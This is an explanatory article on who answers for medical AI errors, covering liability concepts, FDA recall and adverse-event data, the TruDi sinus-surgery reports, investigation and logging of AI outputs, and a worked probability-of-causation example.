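# Accountability for AI errors in healthcare: who answers for them, what stands in the way, and what has been proposed

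## What does it mean to be accountable for a medical AI error?

Accountability for medical AI errors concerns who must explain, pay for and correct the harm when artificial intelligence (AI) software contributes to a mistake in a patient's care. Hospitals use such software to read scans, predict which patients will get worse and draft medical notes. Medicine and law have long-standing ways of dealing with doctors' mistakes and faulty devices. An AI error often combines elements of both, and several organisations have usually contributed to it.

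Suppose a hospital runs a deterioration alert. This program recalculates each patient's risk of collapse from pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, and pages the ward nurse when the risk passes a threshold. One night a man recovering from bowel surgery develops sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. His score climbs but stays just under the threshold, so the program doesn't page the nurse. The nurse, who has eight patients, thinks at midnight that he looks grey, but takes the lack of a page as a reason to see someone else first. He dies two days later. It later emerges that the developer's training data included few surgical patients, and that the hospital had raised the threshold in the spring because staff complained of false alarms.

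"Who is responsible?" can mean several things here. The family may want to know who owes them an account of that night, who deserves blame, or who will compensate them. The ward manager may want to know who will fix the alert before the next patient needs it. These questions can have different answers. The hospital holds the records and can reset the threshold today, but only the developer can retrain the model, and possibly nobody deserves much blame. Even the legal question alone is hard for the people involved. A consultant psychiatrist interviewed in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) supposed that the clinician of record would probably be liable for following a wrong recommendation, then wondered about the hospital and the software company. Jordanian law did not settle the question, and the psychiatrist said every AI-assisted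 decision felt "like standing on sand".

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Accountability is the duty to explain what happened, accept its consequences and put it right. People are morally responsible for an outcome if it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it, which most philosophers think requires some control over the outcome and some knowledge of what they were doing. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it.

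Each kind of accountability can exist without the others. An employer can be liable for a nurse's mistake even if no manager did anything wrong. A developer that hides bad test results is blameworthy even if no patient is harmed and nobody has a claim. Patients can also be compensated without anyone deciding who was to blame. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (El‐Sayed, Geelani and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the United States and United Kingdom, where a patient must show that a specific party (historically the clinician) is liable, with Sweden and New Zealand, where no-fault schemes can pay without proof that any individual was at fault. The dead man's family might get money sooner in Sweden, but they would still need someone to tell them why the pager didn't go off.

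The scoping review *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* (2025) notes that the literature can use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably. Authors who separate the terms do not all do so in the same way. In *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) use "responsibility" for an actor's duties and causal contribution, and "accountability" for the mechanisms, such as documentation and audit, through which the actor answers for them. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a review of AI in gastroenterology, divides moral responsibility into causal, role, capacity and virtue responsibility, plus accountability. This finer division might be useful in the ward case because it distinguishes the person who raised the threshold, which was among the causes of the death,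 from the nurse, whose role included watching the patient.

A person or an organisation has to answer for a medical AI error, because the software cannot. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* gives the philosophical reason, which is that an algorithm has neither moral agency nor intentions. *Artificial intelligence in hospitals* (Gaddas, Ben Dhiab and colleagues, 2025) gives the legal one. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or insure it, and it owns nothing with which to compensate a victim. In 2020 the European Parliament rejected a proposal to create an "electronic legal personality", partly out of concern that it would dilute human accountability. *Beyond the algorithm* (Cano Abadía and Goisauf, 2026) relays a warning that calling a system an "assistant" or an "ally" suggests a moral standing it lacks, and can make the professionals around it seem less answerable than they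 are.

For hospitals, the most usable breakdown comes from Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, who reviewed 22 studies alongside American federal rules. They name four dimensions of accountability that people frequently conflate:

- legal liability, meaning exposure to civil claims and regulatory action when AI-related harm occurs;
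- clinical responsibility, the duty of treating clinicians to review AI outputs and act on them;
- institutional governance, which covers the hospital's obligations when it buys, monitors and oversees a system;
- vendor obligations, the duties of developers and suppliers of electronic health records regarding accuracy, updates and transparency.

In the ward case, the nurse's choice at midnight falls under clinical responsibility, the raised threshold under institutional governance, and the limited training data under vendor obligations. These three categories describe duties and who owes them, while legal liability is one possible result of breaching those duties. A hospital that treats all four as separate could conclude that its lawyers handle liability and its nurses handle safety, and leave nobody in charge of the threshold.

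### What each party controls and knows

Madeira and colleagues propose that accountability should depend on who controls the source of a risk and who can prevent foreseeable harm. Their proposal is a good way to introduce the parties.

The developer is the company or team that builds and supplies the system. It chooses the data and the design, tests the product and states what it is for. It knows, or could know, how often the model fails in testing and for which patients, but it does not see how the product is used on the ward. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or health system that uses the product. It decides whether to buy it, where alerts go, who gets training and what happens when nobody responds to an alert. It can check the model against its own patients, but often cannot inspect how the model works. The clinician controls what happens to an individual patient and knows things that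 no database contains, such as whether the patient looked grey.

Regulators decide whether certain products may go on sale, largely on evidence that developers submit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the American system evaluates a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely unchanged in use, which fits AI products poorly. El‐Sayed and colleagues note that sovereign immunity typically shields regulators from liability if they misjudge a product. Insurers pay claims and set the price and terms of cover, so they can influence what hospitals and developers do, but they mostly learn of a problem after someone has been hurt. Patients bear the harm and have almost no control. Gaddas and colleagues point out that patients may not even be aware of the part AI played in their diagnosis or treatment.

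Moral responsibility usually requires both control and knowledge, but here a party with one tends to lack the other. The nurse could have walked to the bed but knew nothing of the training data. The developer knew about the data but had no say over the threshold. The hospital changed the threshold and may never have asked how the model performed on surgical patients. Much of the dispute would be about whether it should have asked.

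People's views on who should be held responsible vary considerably, partly with their own role. Cano Abadía and Goisauf cite a survey of men undergoing prostate scans who held hospitals responsible first, then radiologists, then developers. The population-health literature tends to favor leaving health professionals in charge, on the grounds that a human is always in the loop. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these products, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Providers have an obvious interest in that answer. Their argument is reasonable for the product itself, but it has little force when a hospital has changed a setting.

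### Negligence, product liability and medical devices

Four legal terms recur in this subject. Negligence is harm caused by failing to take the care the law requires. For clinicians, that is the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances. Product liability is a producer's liability for harm caused by a defective product. In its strict form, the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, but not that the producer was careless. A medical device is, roughly, a product intended for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease, and software can qualify even if it isn't part of a machine.

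Madeira and colleagues sort possible claims along these lines. A product claim concerns whether the software was defective, an organisational negligence claim concerns how the hospital bought, validated, monitored and staffed it, and a malpractice claim concerns whether the individual clinician reasoned and acted competently. The ward case could lead to all three, and courts would then have to decide how much each failure contributed.

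They also insist that meeting regulatory requirements does not settle whether care was reasonable. A hospital can use a compliant product negligently, for example by installing it without training anyone. A clinician can meet the standard of care by overriding a compliant product when its output does not fit the patient. A certificate for the deterioration alert would therefore be relevant but not conclusive evidence about that night.

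### Kinds of clinical AI, and how far they act alone

Different kinds of clinical AI fail in different ways. Image analysis software looks for patterns in scans, slides or video. In colonoscopy, computer-aided detection (CADe) marks possible polyps on the screen, and computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) classifies a polyp once someone has found it. A tissue sample can often show later whether the software was right. Risk prediction models, such as the deterioration alert, use a patient's records to estimate a probability. A single miss does not necessarily mean the model malfunctioned, because a model designed to catch four in five deteriorating patients will miss one in five when it works as specified. Generative systems produce new text or images, including draft notes and answers to patients' questions, and can state false things fluently. Agents carry out a series of steps towards a goal,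 perhaps ordering a test and then acting on its result, so a mistake can reach the patient as an action instead of as advice.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of how clinicians work with AI systems. Of these, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation and only 11 concerned administrative or documentation work. The studies often discussed accountability but rarely examined it empirically.

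Another important distinction is how much the software does without a person. Assistive AI informs a clinician, who makes the decision, while autonomous AI acts or reports without a clinician reviewing each case. Several authors divide this range more finely, using the six levels of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) adapts them as follows.

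| Level | In a car | In clinical care | Who has authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The driver does all the driving | A dentist reads an X-ray unaided | Clinician |
| 1 | The car helps with steering or speed | Software highlights a suspicious area | Clinician |
| 2 | The car handles both while the driver watches the road | Software proposes a diagnosis or plan, which the clinician approves or rejects | Clinician |
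| 3 | The car drives in set conditions and the driver takes over on request | A robot guides an implant along a path the clinician approved, and the clinician can stop it | Shared |
| 4 | The car needs no rescue within set conditions | A system plans and runs a multi-step workflow, passing exceptions to a clinician | Mainly the system, within strict limits |
| 5 | The car drives anywhere | A hypothetical unit screens or treats patients with no live supervision, for a narrow range of problems | The system, with institutional oversight |

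In Shujaat's account, the software informs and the clinician acts up to level 2. From level 3, the clinician authorises an aim and the software carries out part of the work, which makes it harder to treat the result as simply the clinician's own act. El‐Sayed and colleagues likewise expect responsibility to shift towards hospitals and manufacturers as automation increases, especially for errors that a clinician could not have controlled. They cite Digital Diagnostics, whose LumineticsCore system screens autonomously for diabetic eye disease, as a developer that carries its own malpractice insurance.

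The numbered levels are less exact than they look. El‐Sayed and colleagues place CADe at level 1, CADx at level 2, and software that reads video from a swallowed camera capsule at level 3, even though a human must verify its results. By Shujaat's definitions, the capsule software would seem to belong at level 2, because it recommends but does not execute anything. Shujaat's scheme has not been empirically validated, and he applies it to individual tasks because one product may work at several levels. Another difficulty is that the deterioration alert would count as level 1 or 2, with the clinician in full authority, even though on the night in question it produced no output for the nurse to approve or reject.

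A level also leaves out how bad a mistake would be. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describe the FDA's approach as having two axes, how independently a device acts and how consequential an incorrect output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the structure but wants refinements. Two axes seem better than one, because software that independently changes an insulin dose poses a very different risk from software that independently reschedules a routine check-up.

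### How much AI is in use

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices had reached 1,614 entries by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). The agency authorised 6 devices in 2015 and 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the total, about three-quarters, and cardiovascular medicine for 154. Gastroenterology and urology together have 27. Nearly all the devices, 1,553, reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a developer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Only 21 went through premarket approval, the most demanding route.

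This counts listed products, not the hospitals using them. Conteh and colleagues cite survey research in which 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. They also write that 79% of all hospitals use models from their electronic health record supplier. That share can't be larger than the share using any predictive model, so the 79% makes sense only as a proportion of the hospitals that use predictive models. Hospitals in a larger health system were also 26.8 percentage points more likely to use machine learning than independent ones.

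The FDA list also omits software that American law does not class as a device. According to the Congressional Research Service, the main exclusions include administrative support, electronic patient records, and decision support that meets certain criteria, including that a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. These exclusions matter most for generative AI. Mesko found no authorised device that used it as of September 2026, although in March the FDA had given a patient-facing application from RecovryAI its "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed development and review. However, clinicians already use generative software to write notes. Madeira and colleagues describe these tools as primarily administrative, with indirect but potentially important effects on care, since a summary that drops a qualifier or overstates a diagnosis stays in the record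 for the next clinician to rely on.

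## What errors have been documented, and how many go unrecorded?

Nobody knows how many patients clinical AI has harmed. Most of the evidence is American: recalls of devices on the FDA's list, reports of malfunctions and injuries that the agency collects, and a few cases that researchers, journalists or lawyers have looked at closely. The recalls and reports miss many AI errors and include many events unrelated to AI.

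### Recalls

A recall is a manufacturer's correction or removal of a product already on the market, which for software often means a patch or a warning to users. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). The researchers counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one recall event, for a total of 182. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events, and delayed or lost function caused 44.

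Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. These are shares of recalls, so they don't mean that manufacturers recall AI devices twice as often as other devices. Most of the AI devices (96.6%) had no recall in their first year.

After adjusting for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose manufacturers had reported no clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They suggest that the 510(k) route, which doesn't require prospective testing on people, may miss early failures. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

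In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question with a different method and found a weaker association. They modelled the time to recall for 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 by August 2024, after a median of 458 days. In the raw figures, 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study had been recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. Most of that gap disappeared after adjusting for other characteristics. For a typical device with no safety reports, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with wide ranges around both estimates. Ren and colleagues emphasise a higher risk for devices with missing information about studies, but the hazard ratio was 1.39 with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which is compatible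 with no difference.

Hardware may explain part of the disagreement. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with equipment, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference. A CT scanner with one AI feature can count as an AI device, and its manufacturer may recall it over a part that has nothing to do with AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons for 113 recalls of 40 devices. About three-quarters involved software, including images that could come out flipped and a viewer that might bring up another patient's scan for comparison, neither of which is obviously a failure of AI. The list also includes short battery life, a probe handle that might crack, and lubricating grease that left marks on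 head scans, a fault that clinical testing of an algorithm would not have found.

Missing validation is a reason for caution about a device, but these studies can't show that validation would have prevented the recalls. The counts are also too low in one respect. Lee and colleagues had to leave out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, so their total doesn't include failing models that developers fixed in routine updates.

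### Adverse-event reports

The FDA's main database of device injuries and malfunctions is MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must file certain reports, and clinicians can file reports voluntarily.

The number of reports involving AI varies by source. Lin and colleagues found 489 for the 691 devices they examined: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Only 36 of the devices had any reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A Reuters special report from February 2026, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, gives a figure of at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

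Babic and colleagues read individual reports as well as counting them, and much of what they found is of little use for judging AI. Two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a home glucose meter with an app, account for 594 of the 943 reports. Many of the glucose meter reports were due to user error, such as an expired strip cartridge. MAUDE had two reports under "death", both about users of the meter, and neither gave any reason to think the meter was involved. In one report under "injury", a hospital patient got a negative result from a heart-scan analysis, then later had serious chest pain and needed urgent catheterisation. The manufacturer investigated and found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

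A company may have many reports because it is diligent about filing them. A small number isn't necessarily reassuring. One remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that didn't reach the people who should have received them.

The reports also lack basic details. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, which matters more for AI than for most devices because a model that works in one hospital can fail in another. The date was missing from 32% (compared with 22% for medical devices generally) and the reporter's occupation from 30% (compared with 13%).

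### The sinus-surgery reports

The reports on the TruDi Navigation System are alarming, and nobody has yet established what caused the injuries they describe. TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning in 2021, about three years after the product went on the market. Acclarent says the new software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

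According to Reuters, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after it. At least 10 people were hurt between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

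Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. The same surgeon operated on them, in June 2022 and May 2023. One patient alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. The other alleges that the surgeon had warned Acclarent about unresolved problems, that the company's president wanted AI "as a marketing tool", and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters couldn't establish whether the surgeon gave any such warning, and a court order keeps the supporting material confidential. Acclarent paid the surgeon more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024.

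Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the injuries to the system or its AI. Most of the reports concern the location of instruments, while the AI feature that Acclarent described identifies anatomy and plans a route. The two could be connected, but showing an instrument in the wrong place wouldn't by itself prove that the AI was at fault.

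Often the only investigation on record is the manufacturer's own. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16, that its device had missed only one event, and that some of the others involved the display of data. It declined to explain each incident fully, so outsiders have little way to check its account.

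### Healthcare costs as a measure of need

The cause is much clearer in an older case, because researchers could compare an algorithm's scores with patients' actual health. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. It predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, which users treated as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

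Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. Conteh and colleagues class the case as a documented failure, not merely a potential risk. They describe these figures as the proportion of Black patients found eligible, but the figures are the proportion of selected patients who were Black.

The software worked as designed and predicted costs reasonably well, but the developer had chosen the wrong thing to predict. A doctor looking at one patient's score would have had no particular reason to report a malfunction.

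### Other ways that models fail

A model can do badly on patients unlike those in its training data. Babic and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a skin cancer program that relies on contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so raises more false alarms in paler patients. Hospitals often can't tell whether a product suits their own patients. Only 31 of the 691 FDA summaries that Lin and colleagues read reported the demographics of the people studied. An August 2026 report in *PLOS Digital Health* found that 62% of AI device studies used small, homogeneous groups, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. These studies often excluded pregnant women, children and people who didn't speak English.

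Accuracy can also fall without any change to the model, a problem known as performance drift. One form is covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes. If the ward with the deterioration alert starts taking frailer patients, more of its patients will be of a kind that was rare in the model's training data. The other form is concept drift, in which the same measurements come to mean something different. If the ward starts giving more patients a drug that slows the pulse, a pulse of 90 becomes a more worrying sign than it was in the training data, but the model still scores it as before.

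Updates can suddenly change a model's performance. A new version may be better on average but worse for some patients, and an update to another system, such as the laboratory's, can alter the data the model receives. One of the TruDi plaintiffs alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before the software changes.

Generative software can also invent details. A language model writes a clinical note by producing likely text. Since many notes that mention a cough go on to say that the lungs sounded clear, the software may add that remark even when the doctor never listened to the patient's chest. The false remark will read just like the correct sentences around it. The recall and MAUDE studies couldn't have counted such errors, because they started from the FDA's list, which leaves these tools out.

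### Why errors go unrecorded

Hospitals fail to record a great deal of patient harm of all kinds. The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined how hospitals handled 299 harm events among 770 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. The hospitals failed to capture 49% of the events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm, under which staff didn't consider the event harmful or said that recording it wasn't standard practice. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture. The companion report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that they also passed few of them on to federal or state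 authorities.

AI makes several steps in reporting a harm more difficult. Someone first has to connect the harm with the software. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists failure to make this connection among the reasons staff under-report problems with medical devices of all kinds, along with not knowing how to report and a culture of not reporting. The connection is easier to miss with AI because a risk score in an electronic record may look like any other number. Guidance from the Patient Safety Authority (2025), which runs Pennsylvania's incident database, notes that a clinician may also follow a wrong recommendation without anyone identifying the error until much later.

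Missed cases are especially hard to find. Staff can see a false alarm on a screen, but when the deterioration alert failed to page the nurse, there was no message to question. To find such misses, a hospital has to review the patients who deteriorated and check which of them the model had scored as safe. Babic and colleagues also suggest that doctors may ignore a tool that is merely useless rather than report it.

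Staff who want to report an AI error may find no suitable place to record it. The Patient Safety Authority asks them to write "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and the product's name in the free-text description of an event. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025), a preliminary study, searched for AI events this way, but a search can miss any event whose reporter left the words out. MAUDE sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and has no way to report drift.

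A report describes one event, but some AI errors exist only across many patients. One wrong prediction, such as one miss by the deterioration alert, doesn't show that a model malfunctioned. If the model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease and only 30 have it, the model is badly miscalibrated. Babic and colleagues point out that a reporting system built around individual events won't detect this.

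Underreporting compounds at each stage. If hospitals record half of all harms, staff recognise the software's part in a fifth of those, and someone reports a tenth of the recognised cases to a regulator, the regulator learns of one case in a hundred. The first fraction has evidence behind it, but the other two are guesses that nobody has the data to replace.

### What a rise in reports can show

More reports can mean more harm, more use or better reporting. Pennsylvania's patient safety reports, most of which have nothing to do with AI, rose by 3.6% in 2025 to 326,672. But the preliminary rate for hospitals fell by 0.5 that year, to 32.0 reports per 1,000 patient days (Patient Safety Authority, 2026). The Authority's director welcomed a 9.5% rise in reports in 2024 as a sign of a healthy reporting culture, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania’s patient safety database tops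 300,000 reports, a first in 2024*.

Pennsylvania can calculate a rate because it has a count of the days patients spent in hospital. MAUDE doesn't record how often clinicians use a device, so it can't show whether one product is safer than another.

Reports are still a good reason to investigate. Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with adverse-event reports (39%), compared with 4% of the rest. TruDi had roughly nine times as many reports a year after the change as before it, which seems far too large an increase to ignore. The increase could come from a fault in the AI or elsewhere in the product, many more operations, or closer attention from surgeons and lawyers. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the number of operations with each version of the software and the system's logs from the operations that went wrong.

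## Why is it hard to show what caused the harm?

Suppose the dead man's family do suspect the deterioration alert, and the hospital agrees to investigate. The investigator has to find out why the program didn't page the nurse and whether a page would have saved the man. Much of the evidence on the first question existed only while the program was running and may be gone. No record can directly answer the second question, because the page was never sent.

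Johnston, Adams and Kalra argue in *After harm involving AI* (2026) that investigators should establish what caused the harm before anyone assigns responsibility. They recommend following the patient's journey and reconstructing how the software, the staff and the clinical environment interacted at the time. Investigators never have full access to what a clinician was thinking, so they rely on the evidence available. Johnston and colleagues think investigators can do the same for software, without examining every internal computation, if someone has kept enough evidence.

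### Reconstructing the event

The investigator first needs to know which version of the model was running that night and with what settings, including the hospital's threshold, which affected the result as much as the model did. The developer may have replaced the model since then without telling the ward. Gaddas and colleagues add that some systems keep learning in use and can change their own decision criteria, which makes the original fault harder to trace.

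Generative tools have more settings to recover. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical complaint about a bank's chatbot. The bank would need to know the chatbot's version at the time of the exchange, the features that were switched on, the prompt templates (standing instructions added to each request) and the decoding settings (which control how the model picks its words). A hospital investigating a false sentence in a clinical note would need the same details, and the vendor may be the only one who has them.

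Investigators also need to know what input the model received. The patient's chart is a poor substitute for a record of that input, because staff add results and correct entries later, and the model may have received a value late or not at all. The age of the data can also matter. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) logged every prediction of BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test, a blood test for poor circulation, was under two hours old, and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily mistake the falling score for a sign of recovery when nobody had measured the patient's lactate for most of a day. An earlier evaluation had looked for this problem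 and found only a minor effect, but it had left out the time points with missing measurements.

Often nobody has stored the output either. Hospitals' electronic records keep audit logs of what staff open and change, but Noori and colleagues point out that these logs don't record the use of AI models. The investigator could try running the model again, which should work if the model always gives the same answer to the same input and the old version and exact input still exist. Rerunning is less reliable for a language model. At a San Diego hospital, Noori and colleagues logged a language model that answers questions about sepsis care from patients' notes. It gave the same answer on every run for 83.6% of patient-question pairs. When asked whether a note showed that the patient had already left hospital, it gave inconsistent answers across runs for 36.6% of patients.

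The investigator also has to establish what staff saw and did. A correct calculation can still mislead if the screen presents it badly. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes *Lowe v. Cerner*, in which an American court upheld a claim that a drug-management program had a defective interface. Doctors believed they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* says that after an adverse event, parties may need to know which alerts were displayed, what the user did and whether anything was overridden. It also says that logs must be synchronised. If the pager's clock and the ward computer's clock differ by ten minutes, nobody can tell whether a nurse acted before or after a page. The same review warns against letting this record-keeping become indiscriminate surveillance of clinicians. In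 the ward case, a log might show that the program sent no page and that the nurse opened the man's chart at 11.50, but only the nurse can explain the decision to see someone else first.

Noori and colleagues propose a standard record, MedLog, for each use of a model. It has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, the model's internal workings, the outputs shown, the outcome, and any feedback. The outcome is the hardest to interpret. In Bern, clinicians ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms and in 60% of comparison periods. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or the clinicians may have noticed the deterioration themselves. Noori and colleagues accept that MedLog records can show that one event followed another but may not show that the first caused the second.

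*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* explains that in drug safety, a report of a side effect is only a suspicion until someone investigates, as a separate step, whether the drug was responsible. AI monitoring focuses more on detecting statistical deviations than on understanding them, so a hospital may switch off a useful model when the fault was in a scanner or other software. Like the TruDi reports, data from products already on sale often can't isolate the AI component's contribution, according to *From model failure to system harm*.

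### What a claimant has to prove

Patients may struggle to prove that AI caused a poor outcome, according to the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen. He said they may also struggle to get information about a product's inner workings and to propose a reasonable alternative design. Cohen made these comments to *The Guardian*, and Medical Brief's *Potential of medical liability pitfalls with increasing AI use* relays them. He also co-wrote *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), a report on a summit convened by the medical journal *JAMA*. That report deals with liability only briefly, noting that there is little case law.

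Evidence is hard to get partly because developers treat their models as trade secrets. Even a developer with nothing to hide has a reason to resist detailed logs. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could use them to copy a model or reconstruct its prompts. However, Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that courts may draw adverse inferences against a party that withholds evidence. New European rules also add disclosure duties and presumptions.

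Mello and Guha studied 51 American court decisions about physical injuries involving software, in healthcare and elsewhere. Claimants struggled when they could show only that the software had made an error, because courts wanted to know how and why it happened. Most states also require someone suing a manufacturer to show that a reasonable, safer design existed, which is hard to do for a model that learned from data. In the ward case, the obvious safer design is a model trained on more surgical patients. To prove that it would have helped, the family's expert would have to build such a model and show that it scored the man above the threshold without becoming much worse for everyone else. The expert couldn't do that properly without the developer's data.

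Flaws outside the model are easier to prove. For example, if a screen shows a risk score without the age of the blood test it is based on, a safer design would show the age. The interface flaw in *Lowe v. Cerner* was of this kind.

A claimant has to show both that a wrong output came from a defect and that a different output would have changed what happened to the patient. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from NSO, which arranges malpractice insurance for nurses, notes that the opacity of AI tools makes the first hard to prove.

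### A worked example

Suppose clinicians miss 20% of cancers when they read scans unaided, but 40% when an AI wrongly tells them the scan is clear (these figures are invented). A clinician misses a patient's cancer after a false all-clear, and the patient wants to know whether the AI caused the miss.

Take 100 patients with cancer and a false all-clear. Clinicians miss 40 of them, and would have missed 20 without the AI. The AI therefore accounts for 20 of the 40 misses, but nothing identifies which 20. For any one of these patients, the chance that the AI made the difference is 50%. Epidemiologists write this as

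probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR

where RR, the relative risk, is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. Here RR = 0.40/0.20 = 2, and 1 − 1/2 = 50%.

A "more likely than not" test requires a probability above 50%, so the claim narrowly fails, even though the false all-clear doubled the risk of a miss. If a court relied on this figure alone, all 40 patients would lose, including the 20 whose cancers the AI caused clinicians to miss. A change of one percentage point in either rate can reverse the result.

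| Missed unaided | Missed after a false all-clear | Relative risk | Probability of causation | More likely than not? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40% | 2.00 | 50.0% | No |
| 20% | 41% | 2.05 | 51.2% | Yes |
| 19% | 40% | 2.11 | 52.5% | Yes |
| 20% | 39% | 1.95 | 48.7% | No |
| 21% | 40% | 1.90 | 47.5% | No |

Real studies are unlikely to be this precise. Testing 200 cases under each condition would give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points for the 40% rate and 5.5 for the 20% rate. Angus and colleagues note that few AI tools have been through randomised trials, and that a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, the users' training and the setting. Rates from one hospital may not apply to another.

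The formula also assumes, among other things, that the two groups of cases are equally difficult. This is doubtful, because an AI may well miss the same faint cancers that people miss. If clinicians would have missed 30% of these particular cancers unaided, the probability of causation drops to 25%.

Another assumption is that a false all-clear never helps anyone. A clinician who distrusts the software might check a scan more carefully because the AI called it clear. If that led clinicians to catch 5 of the 20 cases they would have missed without the AI, only 15 of the 40 misses would have happened anyway, and the AI would have caused the other 25, or 62.5%. So if the groups are comparable but this assumption is false, the AI caused at least 50% of the misses.

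The calculation also applies an average to an individual radiologist. One who rarely misses cancers unaided would have a lower baseline, which would strengthen the claim that the AI made the difference. The missed cancer must also have led to injury. If there is a 60% chance that the AI caused the miss and, independently, a 60% chance that earlier treatment would have prevented the death, each is more likely than not, but the chance that both are true is only 36%.

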